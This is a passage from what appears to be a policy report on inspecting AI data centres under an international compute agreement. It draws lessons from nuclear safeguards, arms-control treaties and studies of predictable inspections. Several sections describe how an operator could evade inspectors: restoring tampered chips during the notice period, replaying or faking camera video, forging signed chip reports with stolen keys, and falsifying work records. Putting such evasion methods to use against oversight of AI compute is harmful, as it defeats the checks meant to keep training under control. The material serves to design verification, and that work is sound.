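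Dechenaux and Samuel's *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off* (2014) adds a supervisor whose effort the regulator can't observe, so the regulator may have to reward successful inspections. In their *Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (2019), which models competing firms, surprise inspections do not always produce more compliance than announced ones. A high fine therefore does not remove the need to keep the inspection date secret, and it makes the date more valuable to anyone who might sell it.

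Fines can also only go so high, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and it can close down or leave the country. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, the firm's right to walk away caps the penalty. If the cap is too low to deter tampering, the inspectorate has to make more visits or find other penalties, such as refusing to sell the company new chips or prosecuting its managers.

### Penalties that are weak, slow or disputed

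Courts can fine a company, but a powerful state may not expect any serious penalty. If *B* is zero, no number of visits can meet either condition. If a finding has only a 50 percent chance of leading to a penalty, the operator will treat the penalty as half as large. The inspectorate would then need twice as many visits to deter steady tampering. To deter the 60-day run with a gain equal to the full penalty, it would need 8.4 visits instead of 5.3.

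Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the international community may need weeks or months to react seriously to a nuclear violation, much longer than a state might need to turn its material into bomb parts. This delay matters most if the response has to stop the operator before it finishes. Inspectors must then find the tampering early enough to leave time for the response, so the length of the delay has to be subtracted from *D* in the condition. With a 30-day delay, the inspectorate would need 10.5 visits a year to deter the 60-day run instead of 5.3, and with a 60-day delay, no number of visits would be enough.

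In Gan's example, a two-month response delay lets the countries sustain the agreement for only about 11 months instead of 19. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost them more than the agreement is worth.

Gan's model also partly addresses the problem of punishing a powerful state. The penalty is that the other party resumes its own development, which requires no court or vote by other countries. But this deters cheating only if a potential cheater believes the other party would do it. In the underlying scenario, a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses that scenario's risks, the leading country would rather stay behind than restart the race, so its threat isn't credible and monitoring can't deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months of the pause, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

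Governments could also agree on smaller penalties in advance. For example, each delivery of new chips could depend on a recent clean inspection, so a state under suspicion would lose its deliveries without anyone having to decide on sanctions. This would shorten the delay, but it might not deter a state that already had enough chips.

The operator may also dispute the finding. Poor maintenance could have damaged a seal, and a state could accuse the inspectors of planting evidence. Baker and colleagues list ambiguous findings and attribution among the unsolved challenges. If the inspectorate therefore acts only on its clearest evidence, and this cuts the detection probability per visit from 80 to 40 percent, it will need twice as many visits under either condition.

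Punishing on weak evidence would not solve the problem, because it would sometimes punish honest operators too. If a visit to an honest operator leads to the penalty with probability *a*, complying no longer fully protects it, and for steady gains *p* − *a* replaces *p*. With *p* at 80 percent and *a* at 6 percent, the effect is small. But if the inspectorate punished honest operators as often as dishonest ones, the penalty would give operators no reason to comply.

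Agreeing on the standard of proof before anyone is accused may help. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) models inspections in which false alarms are possible and the inspector announces its procedures in advance. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party then complies. For chips, an agreement could state how many altered chips count as a violation and which laboratory will examine them. An operator would find it harder to reject a test it had already accepted, although it would also know which changes the test might miss.

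### When discovery is worth the risk

Some operators may expect a gain so large that they would accept discovery. Suppose a state needs only 10 more days of computing to get a decisive lead, and values this lead at 100 times the penalty. If each visit has an 80 percent chance of detecting the tampering, the inspectorate would need about 210 visits a year, or four a week, to deter the state. At that rate, it could reasonably station inspectors at the site permanently instead.

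Gan finds that no amount of monitoring deters cheating when two countries are equally advanced and any lead is decisive, because a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once and *D* is therefore zero. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, an agreement between equals is possible in Gan's example, but only for about the first year of the pause.

One reply is to reduce the gain from cheating. Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement with good verification would probably be more stable because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. Another is to make compliance worth more, since *B* includes everything the operator would give up. In Gan's example, the pause becomes safer if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it. That makes cheating less tempting, so the agreement lasts about 25 months instead of 19.

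The chance of detection needed to deter an operator also depends on whether it can keep what it has gained. The formula *P* > *V*/(*V* + *B*) applies only if an operator who is caught gets nothing. If it can keep the trained model and only has to pay the penalty, the chance of detection has to exceed *V*/*B*. Once the gain is as large as the penalty, even certain detection would leave the operator no worse off. Inspectors who find a forbidden training run would therefore need the power to stop it and to take or delete every copy of the model, which is difficult if the operator has already sent one elsewhere.

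## Setting the notice period and preserving evidence until inspectors arrive

Only visits that reach the chips before the operator has restored them count toward the visit rate needed for deterrence. Whether a visit counts therefore depends on effective notice, the time between the operator learning of the visit and inspectors reaching the chips. An early warning or a delay at the gate can make this much longer than the notice period in an agreement. Inspectorates in other fields have also looked for ways to preserve evidence while inspectors are on the way.

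### When the operator learns of a visit

Suppose an agreement gives inspectors access two hours after they announce themselves at the gate. With the invented numbers used earlier, 50 technicians could restore 200 chips in that time. But if the inspectors booked their flight 30 hours before landing and then had a three-hour drive, an operator who heard about the booking would have 35 hours, enough to restore 3,500 chips.

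A government sees visa applications and passenger lists, which a company normally would not, and could warn a company it wanted to protect. The government may also know the inspectors by name. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the agency proposes each inspector to the states where that person would work, and each state has to agree.

A visa application can warn a state that inspectors are coming. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA wider access than its ordinary safeguards agreements, reduces this warning. It requires a state to issue inspectors multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. An inspector who already holds one can travel without applying again.

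An inspectorate for chips could also base its inspectors in the country, or often send them there without visiting a particular site. Suppose an operator restores 3,500 chips at every sign of an arrival and needs just as long to disable them again, losing 70 hours of illicit work each time. With 12 arrivals a year, it would lose 35 days. If the inspectors made 36 more trips to other sites, it would lose 140 days in total.

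Under the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, the agency can make some routine inspections without notice, but it is also supposed to tell the state periodically, whenever practicable, in which general periods it foresees inspections. This does little harm at a plant where the operator cannot hide missing plutonium. In an agreement on chips, the operator could use the same information to work out which months were safe for tampering.

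### Two-hour access to centrifuge halls

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium in connected groups called cascades. Inspectors wanted to enter the cascade halls to check that nobody was making highly enriched uranium, but operators wanted to protect the design of their centrifuges. Between November 1980 and March 1983, the countries with centrifuge technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project.

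The operators agreed to admit inspectors to the halls within two hours. Boyer and colleagues report that the parties expected 4 to 12 such inspections a year at plants up to a certain size.

Inspectors could ask for access during an unannounced visit or an announced routine inspection. In an announced inspection, the operator has known for days that inspectors will be at the plant and can guess that they may ask to see the halls, so the effective notice is days rather than two hours.

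The Additional Protocol normally requires at least 24 hours' notice, but inspectors already at a site for another inspection can ask to see any other place there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. If they announced the first inspection a week ahead, though, the operator has had that week to prepare the other buildings too.

Two hours' notice may be short enough for centrifuges, because an operator that had rebuilt a cascade would probably need longer to put the pipework back.

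### Notice periods in other treaties

The table compares notice periods under nuclear safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention and two treaties between Washington and Moscow: the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2010 New START treaty on strategic weapons. It applies the invented restoration rate of 100 chips an hour to each notice period.

| Agreement and type of inspection | Notice in the text | Chips restored by then, out of 10,000 |
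|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards, uranium enriched to 5 percent or less | One week | 10,000 |
| Nuclear safeguards, plutonium or more highly enriched uranium | 24 hours | 2,400 |
| Additional Protocol, separate visit | 24 hours | 2,400 |
| Hexapartite arrangement, unannounced visit | Access within 2 hours | 200 |
| Chemical weapons, plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals | 48 hours before arrival at the plant | 4,800 |
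| Chemical weapons, plants making Schedule 3 chemicals | 120 hours before arrival at the plant | 10,000 |
| Chemical weapons, challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 hours | 10,000 |
| INF Treaty, short-notice inspection | 16 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 9 hours once inspectors name the site | 900 after the naming, at least 2,500 in all |
| New START | 32 hours before arrival in the country | At least 3,200 |

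Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member's territory. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, but it can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside. In that time, the 50 technicians could restore all 10,000 chips with 20 hours to spare.

The convention partly makes up for this by requiring the host to start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they may check vehicles themselves. Up to 24 hours can still pass between the notice and the start of recording. The rules also exempt people on foot and private cars, which matters more for AI chips than for chemical reactors because a person can carry chips out in a rucksack.

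Under the INF Treaty, inspectors named the site only after they had landed. Until then, the host government knew that an inspection was coming but not where. Once the site was named, the host had an hour to stop moving the items that inspectors had come to check, and nine hours to bring the inspectors there. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 and New START in February 2026, but a chip inspectorate could use the same method in a country with many data centres. If ten companies had one site each, each would know only that it faced a one-in-ten chance of a visit when inspectors landed. A single company that owned all ten sites would have to restore the chips at every site where it was tampering to be sure of passing.

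### The trucks at Fallujah

In June 1991, inspectors in Iraq arrived at short notice and could not get in. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council had required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and the IAEA was searching for the nuclear programme with help from a UN Special Commission. The IAEA's second team had 18 members and worked from 22 June to 3 July.

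Inspectors went to Abu Ghraib on 23, 25 and 26 June and to Fallujah on 28 June, according to the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991). Iraq refused access at two sites and took equipment away, although the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved until the inspections ended. The *United Nations Report, Friday, June 28* (1991) describes an American suspicion that the material at Fallujah had come from Abu Ghraib. If so, the visits to Abu Ghraib may have alerted Iraq.

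Inspectors at Fallujah photographed the trucks, which were loaded with coils, magnet pole pieces and vacuum chambers, all parts of machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who tried to stop the convoy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Again Vows U.N. Access to Nuclear Sites*, published a week later. The photographs supported the team's conclusion that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme.

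On the same day, the UN Security Council (1991) demanded immediate access to the objects. Inspectors examined a truck from the convoy several days later and found nothing suspicious on it, according to a caption in the United Nations' *Field Coverage*. Iraq had had time to change the load by then, so the inspection is weak evidence that the truck had carried nothing suspicious earlier. According to a United Nations chronology, a report of 5 July contained Iraqi promises of immediate access and of a right to stop and inspect moving vehicles.

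The order to leave everything in place failed because the team could not enforce it. But the removal became evidence, because inspectors could see the trucks and the equipment was too large to hide. At a data centre, people watching the exits might catch an operator replacing tampered servers with clean ones, but they would not see technicians restoring the chips inside the building or an engineer sending a command over the network.

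According to the IAEA report, the first team noted in May that a building at the Al Tuwaitha nuclear centre had a 7.4-megawatt power supply, far more than its declared use required. Iraq demolished the building and levelled the ground before the second team arrived in June, but the first team's record remained. Chip inspectors would also benefit from recording a site's power supply, cabling and firmware on their first visit, even if nothing looks wrong.

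### Declarations made before the operator knows

Inspectors can learn more from a surprise visit if the operator has already put on record what they will find. Boyer and colleagues base their proposal for enrichment plants on a "mailbox", a secure, tamper-resistant computer where the operator records the state of the plant. By 2006, some fuel-fabrication plants and similar facilities had used mailboxes for two decades.

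At an enrichment plant, the operator would record each uranium cylinder's identification number, weight and enrichment, the station where it was connected, and the times of connection and disconnection. It would make these entries in near real time, before it knew whether inspectors would come that day. An operator that had connected an undeclared cylinder could either declare it and reveal the violation, or omit it and risk inspectors arriving while it was still connected.

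The holding times described earlier ensure that inspectors have something to measure against the declaration. Under the system in use at the time, plants had 11 interim inspections and one annual inventory, with a nominal holding time of 30 days. The proposal, with 14 random visits, would require a holding time about half as long. Boyer and colleagues mostly assumed that an inspector who arrived while a falsified cylinder was on site would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of choosing it for measurement.

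The inspectorate could run cameras continuously instead of switching them on only when it announces a visit. Inspectors could then compare the video with each day's declarations and notice unusual maintenance.

Early declarations also help against borrowing, the IAEA's term for moving nuclear material from one plant to another so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA can respond by inspecting several plants at about the same time, or by making short-notice random inspections based on mailbox entries. An operator with several data centres might likewise try to borrow clean chips for an inspection, but this would be difficult if it had already declared the serial number and location of every chip that morning.

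### The unannounced inspection at Fordow

In November 2022, Iran declared that two cascades of 166 centrifuges each at its Fordow enrichment plant would work as a connected pair to enrich uranium up to 60 percent, and inspectors confirmed this on 22 November. On an unannounced visit on 21 January 2023, inspectors found the cascades connected in a way substantially different from the declaration, as the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) describes. Iran then said it had made the change on 16 January, after an unannounced inspection earlier that day.

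By Iran's own account, the change came straight after a visit. An operator waiting for inspectors to leave would probably act then, but the timing does not prove that Iran did so for this reason. If visits had been a fixed month apart, the new arrangement would have gone undisturbed for weeks. A memoryless schedule averaging 12 visits a year gives a 15 percent chance of another visit within five days. The IAEA had already been increasing how often it checked Fordow.

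Iran's earlier declaration was as useful as the surprise, because without it inspectors would have seen two connected cascades and had no agreed arrangement to compare them with. Iran submitted an updated declaration on 25 January, two days after the IAEA complained in writing.

Fordow is weaker evidence that surprise visits catch reversible tampering, because the new connections were still in place when the inspectors came. If Iran had reversed the change on 20 January, the inspectors might have missed it. Modified pipework made one cascade's configuration easier to change, so it might also have made a change quicker to undo. The IAEA depended on Iran for the date of the switch, but a trustworthy log on a governed chip could record when the chip was changed. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) also reports that inspectors detected particles at Fordow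 enriched to a level inconsistent with the declared one, and such physical evidence can survive a change of pipework.

### Access in Iran in 2026

A short notice period helps only if inspectors are allowed in. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by 27 February 2026 Iran had let inspectors back into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant in early construction, but had not let them into any of the damaged ones.

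Access was slow even at undamaged sites. On 29 January, the IAEA repeated a request to inspect two locations, and Iran replied that it was "currently under consideration". Inspectors visited them on 14 and 15 February, at least 16 days after asking. In the earlier illustration, an operator needed about four days to restore 10,000 chips.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors and that the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran says monitoring talks cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The agency aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month but has been unable to check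 Iran's stockpile for 17 months.

Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it the day before the 2025 attacks began, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

Satellite images have shown the IAEA regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium, and activity at some of the bombed plants. Without access, the IAEA cannot confirm what the activity at those plants is for. Watching a data centre from outside would have the same limitation, because heat and power use could show that the chips were working but not whether their safeguards were on.

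### The first hours of a data centre visit

The inspectorate could combine these measures at a data centre, though nobody has tried the combination on governed chips. The order would matter because the operator learns something from each step.

The inspectors would first travel to the gate unannounced. The inspectorate would then request a signed report from every governed chip on the site, giving the chip's serial number, a fingerprint of its firmware and the number of times it had restarted. Each report would also have to include a random number the inspectorate had just sent, so that the operator could not reuse an old report. If the journey had stayed secret, the notice period would effectively begin with this request. The inspectorate could make the same request on random days without a visit, so that a request alone would not reveal that inspectors were at the gate.

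An immediate freeze would bar anyone from removing hardware, opening racks, changing cables, installing firmware or deleting logs until the inspectors had finished. Customers' jobs could keep running, which would limit the cost to an honest operator. People or cameras would have to monitor the exits, covering bags as well as vehicles.

Suppose the operator kept the inspectors outside for five hours. Its 50 technicians could restore 500 chips, but they would have to open racks during the freeze, and any chip they restarted would show a higher count than in its report. Delay would therefore help the operator much less, provided it could not forge the reports or hide the work from the cameras. The agreement could also treat a delay beyond a set limit as a refusal, except in real emergencies such as a fire.

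Inspectors would name chips by serial number only once they were inside. They should draw the numbers from an inventory that the operator had submitted before it knew of the visit. Otherwise, the operator could leave the tampered chips off the list.

An operator that took a chip or storage drive out of service would have to keep it in a sealed room for a holding period of, say, 30 days. The operator could then no longer explain a missing chip by claiming that it broke and was scrapped the day before. An honest operator would have to wait before sending faulty chips back to the manufacturer, and would need somewhere secure to store drives that might contain customers' data.

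### Checking work the chips have already done

An inventory shows which chips the operator has, but little about how it used them last week. To let inspectors check that, the operator would have to commit to records of the chips' work, for example by sending the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records and keeping the records on site. The fingerprint would expose later changes to the records without revealing their contents, as with the random draw of dates.

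For a training run, the records would include the state of the model at regular intervals and the code and data used in between. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, repeat the calculation on chips they trusted and compare the result with the state saved at the end of it. For a finished model answering users' requests, the operator would record the inputs, the outputs and any random numbers the model used, and inspectors would repeat a random selection of requests. Results can differ slightly without any tampering because of how chips round numbers, so the comparison would need some tolerance.

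These checks could expose tampering that the operator had already undone. A chip that spent Tuesday on a forbidden training run could not also have done the work declared for that day. To supply the declared results on time, the operator would need other chips, and if it had enough undeclared chips, it could have used them for the forbidden run in the first place.

The operator might instead claim that the chips had been idle, or that a small job had taken all day. A power meter that the operator could not alter would show that the chips had been running, and rerunning the small job would show that it takes less time than claimed. The records therefore have to account for all of every chip's time.

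To see how many entries inspectors would need to check, suppose an operator used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run lasting 12 days and falsified those chips' records for those days. If the operator has to keep one entry per chip per day for 30 days, 4 percent of the entries on file just after the run ends are false, and a random sample of 57 would have a 90 percent chance of including a false one. If it has to keep entries for 90 days, only 1.3 percent are false, and inspectors would need to sample 172 for the same chance.

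A longer holding period still gives inspectors more opportunities. With an average of 12 visits a year on a memoryless schedule, the chance of a visit during the 12-day run is 33 percent. The chance of a visit while any false entries remain on site is 75 percent with a 30-day holding period and 97 percent with a 90-day one. The chance of detection would be somewhat lower, because inspectors who came just before the last entries expired would have few false ones left to find.

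Such records would not expose forbidden work that the operator had described truthfully but disguised as something permitted. They also depend on a complete inventory of the chips, and inspectors would need enough trusted computing power to rerun the sampled work.

### When restoring the chips takes seconds

Most measures taken at the gate depend on chips taking time to restore by hand. The table shows which would still help if an operator could restore its safeguards with a single command.

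| Measure | Restoration takes hours or days | Restoration takes seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Access within two hours | Helps if the operator has no earlier warning | Too late |
| Naming chips only after entry | Prevents the operator from restoring just the sample | Too late |
| Freezing hardware and firmware | Helps if someone or something records breaches | Helps only if the chips reliably log changes |
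| Signed reports at the moment of notice | Help if the operator cannot forge them | Help only if the reply has to come before the chips can recover |
| Cameras switched on at notice | Can record technicians at work | See nothing relevant |
| Records committed earlier | Help if inspectors can check them | Help under the same condition |

A short deadline for signed reports could catch some tampering, but not all of it. A message can travel to a distant data centre and back in less than a second, while a chip that has to restart to undo tampering may need minutes. With a one-second deadline, that chip could not recover in time to send an honest report. But an operator that had stolen the chip's signing key could send a false report without restoring anything, and an operator might design its tampering so that the chip could recover without a restart.

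Strict deadlines would also raise false alarms. If one untampered chip in 1,000 replied late because of a network fault, a site with 100,000 chips would have 100 late replies to every request. Inspectors could not treat a late reply as proof of tampering, so an operator that had tampered with only a few dozen chips might hope to blame network faults. Inspectors could still examine the late chips first.

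### Where remote video can be faked

The operator could also fake the video, because it controls the building where the cameras are. It could replay an old recording of a quiet machine hall, send AI-generated images, or build a replica of one row of racks and point the camera at that.

A camera that signs its images makes it harder to replace them on their way to the inspectorate, unless the operator has extracted the camera's key. But the signature proves only which camera took the images. If the operator put a screen in front of the lens, the camera would sign whatever the screen displayed.

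The inspectorate could test whether the video is live by flashing a lamp in the hall in an unpredictable pattern and checking that the light falls correctly on the racks. This would expose an old recording, but it might not expose a replica of the hall with the same lamp, or a system that could add the right light and shadows quickly enough. Overlapping cameras would make a fake harder to produce, and inspectors could look for screens and false walls when they visit. The inspectorate could also compare the video with power readings and the chips' own reports, so that an operator would have to falsify all three consistently.

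Inspectors should own the cameras, choose their positions and install them in tamper-evident housings. Even then, every chip in a rack could have altered firmware while a genuine picture shows the rack undisturbed.

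## What happened when inspected parties could or could not foresee visits

In theory, an operator will exploit anything it can learn about inspection dates. Nobody has tested this on governed chips, but economists have studied how nursing homes, restaurants, polluters, drivers and fish sellers behave when they can guess that a check is coming. What people do when no inspector is there is hard to observe, so the most useful studies rely on separate data, such as payrolls or satellite images.

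### Nursing homes between inspections

American nursing homes receive an unannounced inspection at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. Homes don't know the exact day, but they can easily guess the rough timing because about 74 percent of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, and a visit in the first 35 weeks is very unlikely.

Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, used nursing homes' daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 to track staffing between visits. They combined staffing with two measures of care, the use of physical restraints and of antipsychotic drugs, into an index of effort. Effort was high after an inspection but declined over about 20 weeks, while inspectors might still return to check that the home had corrected its faults. It then stayed low until the next inspection became likely, and rose again.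 Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles increased their effort sooner, which suggests they were responding to the expected date.

Patient survival followed the same pattern in records from 2013 to 2019. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in effort goes with 5.4 percent lower mortality, although the changes between inspections were much smaller than that. A change in the mix of patients does not seem to explain the pattern, because the survival rate predicted from patients' health before admission hardly varied over the inspection cycle.

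Gandhi and colleagues then built a model of how homes weigh effort against the risk of a bad inspection. They used it to estimate what would happen if regulators made the same number of visits with different timing.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections |
|---|---|
| Always 53 weeks after the last one | 771 |
| Current, partly predictable cycle | 886 |
| Same chance every week | 978 |

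Making nursing home visits unpredictable would save about 92 more lives a year, roughly as many as making 10 percent more visits on the current cycle. An earlier version of the paper, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), put the equivalent increase at 12 percent. The gain comes from spreading the risk of a visit more evenly over time, because homes respond strongly when the weekly chance of a visit rises from almost nothing to a few percent, but less to further increases.

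Unpredictable timing also makes extra visits more useful. In the model, 25 percent more inspections would save 226 more lives on the current cycle and 247 on an unpredictable one. But some homes would go a long time without a visit, so the regulator's information about quality would be slightly more out of date.

No regulator has tried this change, so the estimates of lives saved depend on the model. The rise and fall in staffing is firmer evidence because it comes from payroll data. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, also find that nursing homes respond strongly to the inspection itself, and that nearly all of these responses drop as soon as it ends.

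### Warning from a neighbour

Health inspectors in Los Angeles County visit restaurants unannounced one to three times a year, but some restaurants can still anticipate a visit. Hotels, food courts and grocery stores often house several food businesses, and an inspector may check more than one on the same day. Once the inspector enters the first kitchen, the other businesses can guess that they may be next.

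*Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) compared results for the same businesses on different days, using 9,545 inspections of 1,913 such businesses between October 2015 and March 2018. When a business received the only inspection in its building that day, the inspector found 7.75 percent more violations than on days with several inspections, and 16.3 percent more of the most serious kind. The overall increase was about 0.28 violations, from an average of 3.6 on days with several inspections.

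The effect of a warning is probably larger than this. The records do not show the order of visits, so the first business of the day counts as warned even though it had no warning. If inspectors always checked two businesses, and only the second had time to prepare, a surprised business would have about 17 percent more violations than a warned one.

Another possible explanation is that an inspector with several kitchens to check in a day spends less time on each and misses more, even if nobody has tidied up. The county also did not choose at random which businesses to inspect on their own, so inspectors might have been returning separately to kitchens that had done badly. Makofske found similar results after allowing for each business's previous score, which makes that less likely.

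A chip inspectorate could easily repeat the county's mistake. If a team spent a day at one data centre and then went to another owned by the same operator, the second site would have had at least 24 hours' notice, enough time to restore 2,400 chips in the earlier illustration. The inspectorate should send teams to both sites at once, or inspect the second on another random date.

### A Danish trial that found no difference

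The most direct test of announced against unannounced visits found no clear effect. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran a randomized trial in 23 Danish public hospitals between August 2014 and March 2015. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the surveyors and led it to expect the survey two days before the meeting. Eleven hospitals were surveyed when they expected to be, and the other twelve about three months earlier.

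Surveyors rated the hospitals on 113 indicators of organisation, care and patient safety. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0 percent of ratings after a surprise visit and 96.5 percent after an announced one. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The hospitals had little reason to prepare, because the results would stay unpublished and could not affect their accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who expected a visit may have chosen to do nothing. They also describe an Australian pilot study in which more organisations would have missed the accreditation threshold with short-notice surveys than in their previous survey.

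The Danish trial also can't rule out a fairly large effect. Within its margin of error, surprise visits could have found faults in up to 2.5 percentage points more ratings than announced visits, which found them in only 3.5 percent. That would be an increase of about 70 percent. One reason the margin is wide is that ratings within a hospital were much more alike than the researchers had expected, so thousands of ratings from 23 hospitals provided less independent information than planned.

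A trial of chip inspections could fail in the same way. If operators lost nothing by failing an inspection, they would have no reason to restore their chips before an announced visit, and surprise visits would seem to have no advantage. The inspectorate could avoid this by testing its inspections on the specialists it hires to measure how long restoring a chip takes, and paying them for each inspection they pass.

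### Fixed days and fixed places

Air pollution monitoring in the United States resembles a published inspection schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many local monitors measure airborne particles only one day in six, and publishes the dates for the coming year. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to examine air quality on the other five days.

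Particle pollution around these monitors, which ran one day in six, was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7 percent when a county's recent readings had approached the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. It disappeared when a monitor was retired and was absent around monitors that ran every day, so the intermittent schedule is the likely cause.

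Local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions. In a sample of 346 cities and metropolitan areas, Zou found that officials were 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less. The satellite cannot show which factory or driver responded, because it measures a whole column of air over an area 10 kilometres across, once a day at about 10:30 in the morning.

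People can also exploit inspections that always happen in the same place. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) describes a randomized trial of evening checkpoints for drunk drivers in Rajasthan, India, which covered 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. Some stations always put the checkpoint on the road where their chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers, on the same weekday if possible. Others moved it among the three best roads for catching them.

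In areas with rotating checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 29 percent and deaths by 30 percent during the campaign and the three months after it, compared with areas without checkpoints. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. For both kinds together, accidents fell by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent, although the paper's abstract gives these figures for rotating checkpoints alone.

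Drivers apparently learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. After the first two weeks, police caught slightly fewer drunk drivers there than at the rotating ones, even though the fixed checkpoints were on the best roads for catching them. But the trial cannot fully separate the effect of surprise from the effect of wider coverage, because rotating checkpoints also put police on three roads instead of one. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

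Like the drivers, an operator with several data centres could respond by moving forbidden work to a site that inspectors never visit. Randomizing inspection dates would not catch this if inspectors always went to the same site.

### What fish sellers learned from inspectors

Repeated visits can teach people both when to avoid a violation and how to hide one. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. In 2015, the national fisheries service agreed to let researchers randomize its inspections of street markets. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak sent trained shoppers to ask for hake at the stalls, to see what vendors sold when no inspector was there.

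The trial covered 106 groups of vendors who moved together between markets during the week. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one, and did not visit the other 23. A vendor caught with illegal hake faced a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings, and lost the fish.

Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with groups with no intervention. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant. Vendors sold more on days and in markets where they had not experienced a visit, but this evidence is weaker because the fisheries service chose which of a group's markets to inspect.

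Some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh fish on ice and said they had frozen it in August, because inspectors were more lenient about frozen hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls in the inspected groups that still sold hake were doing one or the other. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found neither trick in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one.

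Because of these tricks, counting only the fish on display would have overstated the effect of inspections. By that measure, inspections cut sales by 18 percentage points. When the shoppers also counted hidden and frozen fish, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant.

Two visits a week seemed to work less well than one, reducing sales by 7 points instead of 16. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that frequent visits let vendors learn the inspectors' weaknesses faster. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and their model predicts that frequent visits would do better in the long run. This result is therefore a poor reason to inspect chips less often. It would be better to vary what inspectors examine, so that an operator learns less from each visit about which changes inspectors would miss.

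### Drug tests and traces that fade

In sports drug testing, the evidence disappears on its own. A test can find a banned drug only during its *detection window*, the time before the trace becomes too faint. An athlete can pass if the warning is longer than the time left in that window, just as someone who has tampered with a chip can pass if the warning is longer than the restoration time.

Under the World Anti-Doping Agency's rules, leading athletes in a testing pool must report where they will be and name one hour each day when testers can find them. Testers can also come at other times without notice. An athlete who has three missed tests or reporting failures within 12 months can be banned.

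Ashenden and colleagues (2006) found in *The Effects of Microdose Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Regimens in Athletes* that small doses of EPO, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells, could become undetectable in urine 12 to 18 hours after injection. Laboratories have since improved their tests, so the detection window may now be longer.

Suppose an athlete injects EPO at 11 pm twice a week and testers come only between 6 am and 11 pm. When testing starts, seven hours of the 12-to-18-hour detection window have passed, leaving 5 to 11 hours. A test at a random time during testing hours would have an 8 to 18 percent chance of finding the drug. With an average of ten such tests a year on a memoryless schedule, the chance of catching an eight-week course would be 12 to 25 percent. Doping all year would raise that chance to between 57 and 84 percent.

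Surveys suggest that many athletes who dope escape detection. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich and colleagues, 2018) estimated that 44 percent of athletes at the 2011 world championships had doped in the past year, using a survey method that hides each person's answer. Only 0.5 percent of drug tests at the event were positive. The two figures cover different periods, since a test at a championship cannot detect most doping from months before. The survey estimate also depends on athletes understanding and following the instructions.

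A chip inspectorate should not copy the allowance for missed tests. The allowance is reasonable for athletes, who may be stuck in traffic or forget to update an address, but a data centre stays in one place. In the earlier example, inspectors who visited an average of 12 times a year had a 28 percent chance of catching 10 days of forbidden work. If the operator could turn them away twice without penalty, they would need to come three times in those 10 days to catch it, and the chance would fall to about 0.5 percent.

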